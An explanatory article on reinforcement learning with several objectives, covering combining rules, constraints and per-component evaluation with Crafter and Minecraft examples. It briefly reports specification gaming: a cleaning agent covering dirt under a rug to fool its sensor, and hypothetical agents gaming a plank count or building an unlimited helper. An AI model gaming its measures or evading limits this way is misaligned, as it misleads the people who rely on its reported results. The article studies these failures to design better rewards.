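In Deep Sea Treasure, an agent steers a submarine towards one of several treasures. The more valuable treasures are farther away, and the agent loses a point for each step. Shah and Jeewa used a version with ten best trade-offs between treasure and time, which form a front that bends inwards. They trained an agent for 400,000 steps with each of 11 sets of weights, ranging from all the weight on time to all of it on treasure. The agent kept a separate estimate for each component and used the weighted sum of these estimates to choose its actions.

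They ran the same test with Chebyshev scalarization, a non-linear rule based on how far each component falls short of an ideal value. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and learns many trade-offs at once.

| Method | Trade-offs found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True Pareto front | 10 | 801.84 |

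The weighted sum found the two extreme trade-offs, as the geometry predicts. During training, the agent sometimes found other good trade-offs and then lost them. This is unsurprising with a weighted sum, because a policy in a dent is never the best one for the weights, so further training should move the agent away from it.

*Hypervolume*, a common measure of a set of trade-offs, is the area or volume between them and a fixed bad result. The weighted sum reached 97% of the best possible hypervolume but missed eight of the ten trade-offs. A designer who looked only at hypervolume could easily think the method had covered the front.

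The second game, Four-Room, gave a different result. The agent collects three kinds of shape, so the goal has three components, and the true front is unknown. Shah and Jeewa used 64 sets of weights, with 800,000 steps each. According to their results table, the weighted sum ended with 12 distinct solutions and Chebyshev with 9, though their discussion gives 14 and 11. Most sets of weights therefore led to a solution that another set had already found, or to none. The weighted sum's hypervolume was 71.38, compared with 49 for Chebyshev. Pareto Q-learning couldn't run because it stores values for every combination of state and action, and this game has too many.

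These games are tiny compared with Minecraft, and the Chebyshev agent may have done poorly partly because its learning method isn't guaranteed to reach a point on the Pareto front with that rule. The study is good evidence that spreading weights evenly does not spread the results evenly. The weighted sum did better in Four-Room, so the study doesn't show that weighted sums are always worse.

### Can one number be enough?

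The dispute between Silver's group and Vamplew's involves two different claims. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) claim that maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligence. Their example is an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles, which might have to learn about tides, tools and persuading people to help. A footnote separates this claim from the older *reward hypothesis*, usually credited to Sutton, that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. The older claim matters more for an owner with a multi-part goal. Sutton has held it firmly. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, an online post that takes Vamplew's side, he said in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

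Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover it. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. Silver and colleagues are right that combining the rewards loses nothing if the owner's preferences fit a weighted sum, so the disagreement is about preferences that don't fit one.

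Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied rankings of policies based on their expected returns on each component. They proved that if a single *Markov reward* (the ordinary kind, without memory of earlier steps) ranks every policy in the owner's order, then a weighted sum of the component rewards does too. A more complicated Markov reward therefore can't capture a ranking that no weighted sum can. Apart from trivial cases, this means that a single Markov reward can't express a ranking that puts one component strictly before another, judges a policy by its worst component, or counts how many components reach a target.

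Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found that a Markov reward can't express some goals, even before anyone divides them into components. In a homestead version of one of their examples, the agent plants two fields in turn. The owner wants wheat in one and carrots in the other, but doesn't mind which field gets which. If both arrangements earn the highest possible return, wheat and carrots must be equally good in the first field and equally good in the second. Wheat in both fields would then earn just as much, though the owner doesn't want that. To rule this out, the agent's state needs to include what it planted in the first field, which is the kind of memory that a reward machine provides.

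*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a Markov reward that fits the owner's preferences exists if and only if those preferences satisfy five conditions. One condition, *independence*, requires that someone who prefers plan A to plan B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

A limit on an average can break this condition. Suppose the owner wants as much exploring as possible, provided that the agent destroys no more than 10 crops per game on average.

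| Plan | Exploring | Crops destroyed | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 10 | 20 | No |
| C | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 5 | 10 | Yes |

The owner prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But when each is mixed with C, both mixtures are within the limit and the one with B has more exploring, so the owner prefers that one. No Markov reward can represent this goal. The limit is an ordinary rule about crops, and designers use limits like it all the time, so I find it hard to accept that the owner should want something else. One could conclude that from Bowling and colleagues, who treat their conditions as a description of rational goals.

 

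### A reward that exists and a reward someone can find

The case for one number is much stronger when the goal is one particular behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that any policy that uses only the current state and involves no randomness is optimal under some Markov reward. If the all-rounder is such a policy, the owner could give the agent 1 point each time it does what the all-rounder would do, and 0 otherwise. This single number selects the compromise that no weights on exploring and building could select.

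But the owner would need the all-rounder's policy to write that reward, and having that policy would make training unnecessary. Skalse and Abate also point out that training in a complex world rarely reaches the best policy. A reward therefore has to rank imperfect policies correctly too, which is why they study whole rankings.

Silver and colleagues accept that a designer could in principle encode any behaviour in a reward chosen for the purpose. Vamplew and colleagues answer that this doesn't make such a reward feasible to design. Describing a squirrel as maximising "survival", for example, doesn't help anyone build a reward that produces squirrel-like behaviour.

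Abel and colleagues found an efficient procedure that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But the designer has to supply a complete description of a finite world and, in one version, a list of every acceptable policy. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that suits them all. This matters for Minecraft because it generates a new world for each game.

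Designers usually write a reward, train the agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process", because the designer stops at the first acceptable result and never sees the alternatives. They describe two studies of a wet clutch, a part that has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the two aims, and some of the resulting policies were better than any in the first.

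## Using limits, priorities and diminishing returns instead of a plain sum

No set of weights could select the all-rounder from the three homestead policies, but other rules for combining the scores can. This table applies four rules to the same invented policies, with the exploring score first and the building score second.

| Rule | Explorer (10, 0) | Builder (0, 10) | All-rounder (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
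| Plain sum | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Sum of ln(1 + score) | 2.40 | 2.40 | 3.22 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Exploring score, if building is at least 4 | Ruled out | 0 | 4 |

The all-rounder wins under the last three rules, but these rules treat other policies quite differently. Each of them also makes training harder in some way.

### Diminishing returns

The natural logarithm, written ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra point on a component adds less than the one before:

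combined score = ln(1 + exploring) + ln(1 + building)

Raising building from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the combined score, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10, so the agent gains most by improving its weakest component. Functions that flatten out like this are called *concave*. With this function, an all-rounder beats the two extremes if it scores about 2.3 on each component, whereas with a plain sum it would need more than 5.

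The units can change which policy wins. If the owner divides every score by 10, the explorer's (1, 0) gives 0.69 and the all-rounder's (0.4, 0.4) gives 0.67, so the explorer wins again. This happens because the curve is nearly straight close to zero, so small scores add up almost as they would in a plain sum. It is worth scoring a few imaginary policies by hand before training on such a rule.

Diminishing returns suit a component like exploring, where each new valley adds value but the tenth matters less than the first. They are a poor way to protect the villagers' crops, because a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh a ruined field.

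### The lowest score, and softer versions of it

Scoring a policy by its lowest component prevents the agent from making up for a missing shelter with more exploring. But it makes (10, 4) no better than (4, 4), and it ranks (10, 3.9) below both. Early in training, an agent that can't build anything scores 0 whatever else it does, so the score doesn't help it learn the other components. The owner also has to decide what counts as a 4 for shelter and a 4 for exploring, since the rule compares them directly.

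A soft minimum gives the lowest score most of the influence without ignoring the rest. One version, which Rolf proposed in 2020, sums −exp(−score) over all components. It gives the explorer −1.00, the all-rounder −0.037 and a policy at (10, 4) −0.018, so the extra exploring now raises the total slightly. Above a score of about 4, further gains in a component add almost nothing.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, kept the steep penalty for negative scores and used a logarithm for positive ones:

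- above zero: ln(1 + score)
- at or below zero: 1 − exp(−score)

A gain of 3 then counts as 1.4 and a loss of 3 as −19.1.

They compared this rule with a plain sum and with a threshold rule, which prioritizes avoiding side effects until they are acceptably low. The tests used four small grid games. In two of them, the agent carries bottles and sometimes drops one, which either breaks or can be picked up again. In Doors, the agent should close the doors it passes through. In Sokoban, it should move a box without trapping it in a corner. The agent got one reward for the task and another for avoiding side effects, while a hidden score measured how well it did overall. Smith and colleagues ran each test 100 times, with 5,000 games of learning and then 100 more. Each cell below gives the average hidden score during learning, then after it.

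| Game | Plain sum | Threshold rule | Soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.48, then 27.42 | 1.81, then 36.00 | 6.54, then 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.76, then 43.70 | 27.09, then 43.63 | 27.99, then 43.64 |
| Doors | −0.47, then 25.00 | 3.87, then 43.00 | 4.38, then 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −14.97, then −4.00 | 10.76, then 40.00 | −10.29, then 4.36 |

In three games, the soft rule did better than the threshold rule during learning and equally well at the end. It did badly in Sokoban, where its final average suggests it trapped the box in about four out of five runs.

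Multiplying the side-effect reward by 10 solved this. But multiplying it by 100 also brought the plain sum up to the best score in three games and within 0.1 of it in the fourth, so these games did not strictly need a non-linear rule. The rules differed in how well they worked with badly chosen scales. Smith and colleagues tried nine scalings of the rewards. In Doors, the soft rule reached the top score with eight of them, the threshold rule with seven and the plain sum with four. In Sokoban, the soft rule reached it with three, the threshold rule with seven and the plain sum with two.

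Agents using the threshold rule learned slowly with breakable bottles because of a problem Smith and colleagues call decision paralysis. An agent holding two bottles might drop one whenever it moved, so the rule favoured standing still. An agent in the middle of a wheat field on the homestead could get stuck the same way. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the rule forbids the action a plain sum would choose and leaves no other usable plan.

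Another of their tests is more like the homestead. The agent can move between a food tile and a drink tile, and collecting one resource uses up the other. With a plain sum, the agent settled on one resource (a corner solution) to avoid crossing between the tiles. With either soft rule, it went back and forth.

They then added a gold tile. When gold was very valuable, the agent using their rule spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 for the agent using Rolf's. Smith and colleagues count this as a success because the gains in gold were large and the losses small. But with gold at its most valuable, food and drink each fell by about 2 points per 1,000 steps, a steady loss that would eventually kill the agent in a survival game.

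### Target ranges

Food on the homestead should stay between 12 and 18 out of 20. A logarithm would keep rewarding the agent for eating beyond that, so the owner can use a penalty instead:

food score = −(distance outside the range)²

The score is 0 at a food level of 15, −4 at either 10 or 20, and −36 at 6. Squaring makes the penalty small for slight hunger and large for severe hunger. The agent can finish a wall before eating, but skipping meals all day would lower its score more than the extra work would raise it.

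The case for target ranges comes largely from biology. Animals keep their temperature, water and food within limits, and too much or too little of any of these harms them. An agent whose needs are all within range gains nothing by pursuing them further, so it can turn to something else or stop. Diminishing returns similarly weaken the incentive to keep pursuing components with no natural upper limit. The two combine well on the homestead, where the agent can explore more on one day to make up for exploring less on another but can't eat a week's meals in advance.

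One objection is that a target range limits how much food the agent collects but not how far it goes to secure its supply. The agent might fence off every field in the village or, if it were capable enough, build a helper with no such limits. The usual reply is that the other components should count that damage too, including damage done through a helper, and that a target range is only one of several safeguards an agent needs. This is reasonable, but it makes the range's safety depend on the rest of the goal. The owner can also set the range badly. For example, if the target is unreachable, the agent may sacrifice everything else to get closer to it.

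If the designer applies these formulas to the reward, the agent still receives a single reward. Smith and colleagues instead kept a separate estimate of the return for each component and combined the estimates only when the agent chose an action, which keeps the advantages of a reward vector.

A squared penalty must use the distance itself, not its latest change. Smith and colleagues also tested a squared penalty on side effects, and it did no better than the plain sum. They found that the games reported the change in side effects at each step, which the formula was not designed to handle. On the homestead, squaring the change would punish a starving agent for eating, because the square of an improvement is also positive.

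### Strict priorities

Under a strict priority rule, also called *lexicographic*, the agent compares its options on the most important component and uses the next one only to break ties. Exact ties are rare, so an agent that puts building first would build all week. Designers therefore usually add a threshold, above which a component counts as good enough. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that follow norms, sets out the procedure:

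1. Take the most important component and keep every action whose estimated return reaches the threshold.
2. If no action reaches it, keep only the best ones on that component.
3. Repeat with the next component, using only the actions that remain.

The thesis warns that the threshold may be "somewhat arbitrary", and a small change to it can change which policy is chosen. Suppose building comes first and the owner chooses among the three homestead policies in the same way. With a threshold of 4, the builder and the all-rounder both pass, and the all-rounder wins on exploring. With a threshold of 5, only the builder passes, so it wins.

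According to *LPPG-RL* (2025), many of these methods need thresholds that match the scale of the rewards, and setting them takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Its own method avoids this by adjusting each policy update to respect the higher priorities.

Priority rules are also easy to write incorrectly. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research proposals, which a second model checks against five primary and four secondary requirements. If a proposal meets at least four primary requirements, its reward is the number of primary requirements it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of requirements it meets. The rule is meant to stop secondary requirements from affecting training once a proposal meets nearly all the primary ones. But under the formula as printed, a proposal that meets all five primary requirements earns 5, while one that meets three primary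 and all four secondary requirements earns 7. A designer could have found this problem by scoring two examples. The trained model still did better than the original model on most requirements.

Strict priority works best when there are few components and their order is clear. On the homestead, the crops could reasonably come first, as long as the agent has a way out of a field it has wandered into.

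### Limits with a permitted rate

*Constrained reinforcement learning* maximises one reward while keeping other quantities within limits. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) developed a version for video game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

They first tested how hard it is to get the same result with fixed weights. An agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, in every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven weights satisfied it, and many also gave good results on the main task. With marker and lava, 2 of 49 combinations produced a good agent that met both requirements. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did.

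With their method, the designer sets permitted rates instead of weights. For each behaviour, a program outputs 1 on steps where the agent is doing it and 0 otherwise. They call this output an *indicator cost*. Its average is the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs, so the designer can write "in lava on at most 1% of steps" without first running trials to find a sensible number.

Training then finds the weights. Each limit has a *multiplier*, the weight on its penalty, which changes after each batch of play. In its basic form, the update is:

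new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (measured rate − permitted rate)

The multiplier can't go below zero. Suppose the homestead's owner permits crop damage on 1% of steps, the agent causes it on 5%, and the step size is 10. The multiplier rises by 0.4 after each batch, so the penalty for damage grows until the agent changes its behaviour. If the rate drops to 0.5%, the multiplier falls by 0.05 after each batch, and the other components regain some influence.

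The basic form can fail when a limit is hard to meet. For 7.5 million steps, Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier on this limit kept growing until training collapsed. They solved this by rescaling the multipliers and the main reward's weight so that they always add up to 1.

When they imposed five limits together, the agent learned to respect all five but never learned to reach the goal. On the homestead, this would be an agent that protects the crops by standing still. They solved this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent falls short of 99%, the multiplier for that requirement can also increase the weight on the main reward. The agent then reached the goal and met all five limits. The method also worked with four limits in a much larger world with buildings, lava and 50 pads that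 throw the agent into the air, although training took up to 50 million steps.

The comparison with fixed weights is not entirely even, because the agents with five limits trained for 10 million steps and each agent with fixed weights trained for only 3 million. But the 343 fixed-weight runs used more than a billion steps in total and produced nothing usable. Setting permitted rates looks like a much better starting point for a designer who can say how often something may happen but not what it is worth.

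A designer can also keep the multiplier fixed, which makes it an ordinary penalty weight. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an agent trained to clean a small grid with four patches of dirt, using a sensor that could not distinguish removed dirt from dirt under a rug. The agent covered two patches and delivered nothing to the bin. A second agent, trained with a fixed penalty for covering dirt or ending the game with dirt still in hand, covered none and delivered two. The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because the second agent also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version that gradually lost the demonstrations, performance fell back towards that of the first agent.

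Osei also proved that in this game the sensor's total equals the dirt delivered plus the number of penalised events. A hard cap on those events, for example ending the game after the first one, would therefore guarantee a minimum amount of real cleaning for any given sensor score. A fixed penalty only discourages the events. Osei did not test the hard cap.

### Each step, each game or the average

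Unlike a weighted sum, these rules can favour different policies depending on whether the designer applies them at each step, to each game's totals or to averages over many games. The table compares the all-rounder with the earlier coin toss between the explorer and the builder. It assumes the agent earns its points one at a time.

| When the owner applies the rule | Sum of ln(1 + score): coin toss | Sum of ln(1 + score): all-rounder | Lowest score: coin toss | Lowest score: all-rounder |
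|---|---|---|---|---|
| At each step, then adds the results | 6.93 | 5.55 | 0 | 0 |
| To each game's totals, then averages | 2.40 | 3.22 | 0 | 4 |
| To the average totals of many games | 3.58 | 3.22 | 5 | 4 |

The coin toss averages (5, 5), so the lower of its two averages is 5, but the lower score in every game is 0. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *AETDICE* using a sum of logarithms. An even mix of two extremes scores log 25 when the logarithms are applied to average scores, compared with log 16 for a balanced option. The mix scores only log 9 when they are applied within single episodes.

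A common mistake is to take the logarithm at each step. Every point is then worth ln 2, whether it is the first or the tenth, so returns never diminish and the extremes again score highest.

Limits raise the same issue. If the owner asks for as much exploring as possible with an average building score of at least 4, the best option here is to play the explorer in 60% of games and the builder in 40%. That averages (6, 4), which beats the all-rounder, but most games end without a shelter. Roy and colleagues' permitted rates are averages too, so they don't guarantee that any one game stays within the limit.

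Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, explain when each choice makes sense. Applying the rule at each step suits harm that happens all at once. A hard car crash does far more damage than a light one, and many light bumps don't add up to a hard crash. Applying it to whole episodes suits someone who goes through the process only once, such as a patient having a treatment. Applying it to averages suits a company that processes many videos a day and cares about its typical speed and power use.

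A single problem may need all three. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a work schedule for three people handling toxic substances, who could be harmed by a large dose in one day, by the total over a month or by long-term exposure. They report that considering each of these alone leads to a different schedule, and considering all three together leads to yet another. They describe this combination as a gap in current methods. Kim and colleagues fill part of this gap with a method that applies one rule to each episode and another to the resulting averages.

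The homestead's owner could reasonably choose as follows.

| Component | Rule | When to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay alive | Limit on deaths | Average over many training games |
| Keep fed | Target range | Each step |
| Explore | Diminishing returns | Each game |
| Build and use a shelter | Threshold | Each game |
| Leave crops alone | First priority, or a hard limit | Each game |

Food needs a rule that applies at each step because an agent can go hungry and still have an acceptable average. An agent that spends half its time at a food level of 10 and half at 20 is never within the range, but its average of 15 is in the middle of it.

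### What the agent has to remember

A rule for whole games also makes the agent's best action depend on what it has already done. For example, it should build if it has already explored a lot, and vice versa. As with a reward machine, the policy therefore needs an extra input, in this case the running totals. Researchers call the game's state combined with these totals an *augmented state*. Roy and colleagues gave their arena agent a similar input, which was how often each limited behaviour had occurred so far in the episode.

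With the totals available, Kim and colleagues can turn a rule for whole episodes into an ordinary reward at each step, equal to the amount by which the agent's latest action raises the combined score. With ln(1 + exploring), the reward is 0.69 for the first exploring point, 0.18 for the fifth and 0.10 for the tenth. If later rewards are not discounted, the rewards add up exactly to the score for the whole game, so a standard learning algorithm can maximise it.

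Rules for averages have a different problem. The algorithm needs the policy's true average to calculate how much another point of building is worth, but it has only an estimate from a limited number of games. Suppose the rule is log(1 + average) and the true average is 5, so that a small gain is worth 1/6, or about 0.17, per point. If half the estimates are 2 and half are 8, the calculated values are 1/3 and 1/9, which average 0.22. The errors don't cancel out, so the algorithm overvalues building on average. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that methods of this kind needed many more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning because of this bias. It also presents an estimator that removes the need for the extra samples, at least in how the number of samples grows as the permitted error shrinks.

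An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards once training is over, but an agent that relies on running totals still needs them to update the totals, even if it has stopped learning. Researchers had overlooked this until Vamplew and Foale (2026) pointed it out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*.

In their example, the agent's first move earns (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and on its second move it chooses between the same two rewards. The episode's score is the lower of the two component totals. An agent that remembers its first reward picks the other one and always scores 4. An agent without that memory has to guess, so it scores 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2.

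Vamplew and Foale consider video games an easy case because the code that calculated the rewards in training is still available afterwards. A robot trained with special sensors may stop receiving rewards outside the laboratory. They suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards, and using its predictions during the agent's training as well. In their example, such a model would predict the average, (2, 2), for the first move, which omits the information the agent needs. If a safer option gives (3, 3) every time, an agent trained with the predictions can learn to take it and score 3. An agent trained on the true rewards would keep gambling and average 2.

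A homestead agent can count map squares and damaged crops for as long as the game runs. But if one of its running totals is a score for how nice the shelter is, and people gave that score during training, someone or something has to keep judging shelters after training ends.

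## Measuring every part separately

An agent can earn a high total reward while neglecting a component of its goal, and the total alone won't show the neglect. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) used five learning methods to train agents in Craftax, a harder successor to Crafter with nine floors and 65 achievements. The method with the highest total reward entirely ignored one achievement, eating a plant. Agents trained with E3B, a method that adds a bonus for exploring, ate plants most often but earned significantly less in total.

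The homestead's owner therefore needs a separate measure for each component, and should choose the measures before training, because someone who chooses them afterwards can easily settle on the ones that make the agent look good. The measures should also differ from the reward. If both count planks placed, an agent that places and breaks the same plank all week scores well on both. Here is one possible set.

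| Component | Reward in training | Separate measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stay alive | Limit on deaths | Deaths per hour of game time |
| Keep fed | Squared penalty outside the range | Share of steps with food in the range |
| Explore | New squares, counted once the agent is home | Share of the squares near home that it has visited |
| Build and use a shelter | Reward for a closed space with a roof and a door | Share of nights it sleeps in its own shelter |
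| Leave crops alone | Limit on plants lost through the agent | Share of games in which no plant is lost through the agent |

It also helps to record everything the agent does, because the owner can then apply a new measure to old games without training again. Matusch, Ba and Hafner did this in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020), using recordings from three Atari games and Minecraft. One of their measures was the overlap between the screens an agent reached and those human players reached. Across 26 pairings of agent and game, this overlap had a correlation of 0.67 with the task reward, so the reward was only a rough guide to human-like play. They also included an agent that pressed random buttons and one that did nothing. The homestead's owner should do the same, since an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on crops.

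### Crafter and its score

In Crafter, a player can collect seven things (wood, stone, coal, iron, diamonds, saplings and water), make a pickaxe and a sword from each of three materials, and place a table, a furnace, a stone or a plant. The other five achievements are eating a cow, eating a grown plant, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton, and waking up after sleeping. Each achievement adds 1 to an episode's return, and changes in health shift it by at most 0.9, so rounding the return up gives the number of achievements.

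Hafner measures each achievement by its *success rate*, the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocks it at least once. The *Crafter score* combines the 22 rates:

score = exp(mean of ln(1 + s)) − 1

Here s is a success rate in percent, from 0 to 100. The logarithm gives low rates more weight, as it did for low component scores in the combined rewards. Two invented agents show the effect.

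| Agent | Plain average | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 achievements at 100%, 12 at 0% | 45.5 | 7.1 |
| All 22 achievements at 45.5% | 45.5 | 45.5 |

For the first agent, ln(101) is 4.615 and ln(1) is 0, so the mean is 4.615 × 10/22 = 2.098. The exponential of that is about 8.1, and subtracting 1 leaves 7.1.

The two ways of averaging can rank real agents differently. Rainbow has a higher average success rate than PPO, another standard learning method (23.5% against 21.1%), but a lower Crafter score (4.3 against 4.6). PPO made a wooden pickaxe in 21.1% of episodes, compared with 4.8% for Rainbow, and occasionally mined coal, which Rainbow practically never did. Rainbow was better at things both could do, such as collecting saplings. The gap between their Crafter scores is about the size of the variation between training runs.

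The score still doesn't show which achievements are missing, so an agent that never eats can score the same as one that never fights. It also gives as much credit for raising a rate from 0% to 1% as for raising one from 49.5% to 100%, because both double 1 + s. Hafner intends roughly this, since a first diamond is a real discovery. But a homestead that has a shelter one week in a hundred is hardly better than one that never has a shelter. And since an achievement counts only once per episode, an agent that drinks once and then dies of thirst gets the same credit for water as one that drinks all day.

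The result also depends on writing the rates as percentages. With fractions between 0 and 1, the same formula gives the first invented agent 0.37 and the second 0.45, which removes most of the difference between them. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for Crafter, reports both the score and the return, which is a sensible minimum for reporting results.

### How newer benchmarks report results

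Matthews and colleagues found in early experiments that a reward of 1 per achievement taught agents to avoid Craftax's dungeons, where they were quickly killed. They therefore made achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 226, and report an agent's reward as a percentage of that. They also publish the success rate for every achievement, which shows that agents defeated fewer zombies as training went on, because zombies live only on the surface and the stronger agents spent more time underground. That behavior is reasonable under this reward, but an owner who wanted the surface kept safe would need to know about it.

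An agent can earn a nearly perfect total while missing the same components every time. One that always unlocks the same 20 of Crafter's 22 achievements earns 91% of the maximum. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent much like this, trained for 10 billion steps in Craftax-Classic. It unlocked almost every achievement in each episode but struggled to eat a plant, and it collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes.

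Very different agents can also have similar averages. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) lists success rates on 20 Craftax achievements for several training methods, including two earlier ones, ELLM and OMNI, which average 39% and 43%.

| Achievement | ELLM | OMNI |
|---|---|---|
| Collect water | 89.2% | 0.4% |
| Place a plant | 99.3% | 0.4% |
| Make a stone sword | 0.1% | 79.0% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0% | 77.9% |

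Full lists like this are now common. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adds a learning curve for each achievement, which shows whether success on it never rose or rose and then fell. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports success rates for specific quantities of an item. Its agent got one piece of wood every time and nine pieces 90% of the time, but one sapphire only 1% of the time.

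Benchmarks for language-model agents often have separate scores too, though a leaderboard can still make them hard to find. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 agents for seven hours in a shared survival game and scored each agent on survival (20% of the overall score), combat (35%), building (15%) and crafting (30%).

| Agent | Survival | Combat | Building | Crafting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
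| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 31.4 | 0 | 85.2 | 48.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.6 | 3.9 | 100 | 63.7 | 47.6 |

The winner built nothing, and would have come sixth with equal weights. The instructions told the agents to play the game but didn't ask for a house, so the winner didn't neglect a stated goal. Lin and colleagues also record whether an agent failed at something or never started it, a useful distinction that is lost in a score of 0. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never started building.

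*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) keeps survival out of the main score. In its Minecraft tests, a program checks the agent's progress from game data that the agent can't see, and counts deaths separately. When the agents played from screenshots in real time, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3 on the survival tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 27.7. But DeepSeek's model died 27 times per run, and Claude died 8.6 times.

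### Measures for a set of policies

An owner who hasn't decided how to balance the parts of a goal may want several policies to choose from, and needs a way to measure the whole set. Suppose one training method produces the explorer at (10, 0) and the builder at (0, 10), and another produces only the all-rounder at (4, 4).

In two dimensions, hypervolume is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from a *reference point* to each policy's scores, counting overlaps once. The reference point is a lower bound the researcher picks for the scores. With a reference point of (−1, −1), the explorer's rectangle is 11 by 1 and the builder's is 1 by 11. They overlap in a square of area 1, so together they cover an area of 21.

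| Reference point | Explorer and builder | All-rounder alone |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 16 |
| (−1, −1) | 21 | 25 |
| (−10, −10) | 300 | 196 |

The choice of reference point can decide which method wins. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids an arbitrary choice by pooling every method's results and taking the lowest value of each component on the combined Pareto front. Here that gives (0, 0), where the explorer and the builder add no hypervolume, so an automatic rule isn't necessarily fair. Reporting results with several reference points is safer. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used two for a five-component landing game. Its method won with both, but its hypervolume was about eight times the baseline's with one and five times with the other.

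*Expected utility* needs no reference point. It is the average value that many possible owners would get if each picked their favorite policy from the set. If the owners use weighted sums and every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the explorer and builder together are worth 7.5 and the all-rounder alone is worth 4. Adding the all-rounder to the other two leaves the value at 7.5, because no owner would pick it. But if every owner judges a policy by its lowest score, the explorer and builder are worth 0 and the all-rounder is still worth 4. The researcher has to assume what owners want, but that assumption is at least easier to discuss than a reference point.

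Hayes and colleagues recommend utility-based measures for this reason. In their example of controlling a dam, one round of training nearly doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%. They also describe *maximal utility loss*, the most utility that any owner could lose by choosing from a given set of policies instead of the best possible set. This measure suits owners with unusual preferences, whom an average can overlook. Whatever the measure, they advise testing the policies in new games before choosing one, because the values estimated during training can be wrong.

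*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the return that a single agent gets when given each set of weights as input. Under this measure, an agent that can build well but explores when the owner asks it to build would lose credit.

### Judgements by people and models

The BASALT competition had people compare videos of two agents at a time to judge things that no program can easily measure, such as whether a shelter looks nice. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) provides 3,049 of these comparisons, covering 17 players: 13 competition entries, two simple baselines and two human experts.

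A rating system called TrueSkill turns the comparisons into scores. It estimates each player's skill and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the estimate and a loss lowers it, and the change is larger when the result is surprising or the player is new. After many comparisons, the estimates settle and become more certain. The two humans ended at 2.43 and 2.17, the best competition entry at 0.73, and an agent acting at random at −1.35. These scores only rank the players against each other, so a high score could belong to the best of several bad builders.

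The judges also answered separate questions about each task, and these answers are the most useful for a multi-part goal. The best entry made waterfalls almost as often as the humans did, but did worse at choosing a location and taking the picture. Milani and colleagues suggest using the random agent to check the answers, since it should do badly on everything except causing the least harm. So for the homestead, a good score on crops is meaningful only if the agent also gets something done.

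The judging took 273 hours and cost $14,849, so researchers have looked for cheaper judges. In the MCU framework, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write criteria for each Minecraft task and then score videos of play. It looked at one frame in every 30 and rated six things from 0 to 1: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity. On a sample of 30 videos, this cost about an eighth as much as human rating and took about a fifth of the time.

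Zheng and colleagues report 91.5% agreement with people. This figure is the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, averaged over the six marks. It covers only pairs of videos where people had chosen a winner, and leaves out pairs that people called a tie or equally bad, which are probably the hardest to judge. When they averaged over types of task instead, the figure was 84, ranging from 62 for crafting to 100 for survival and exploring.

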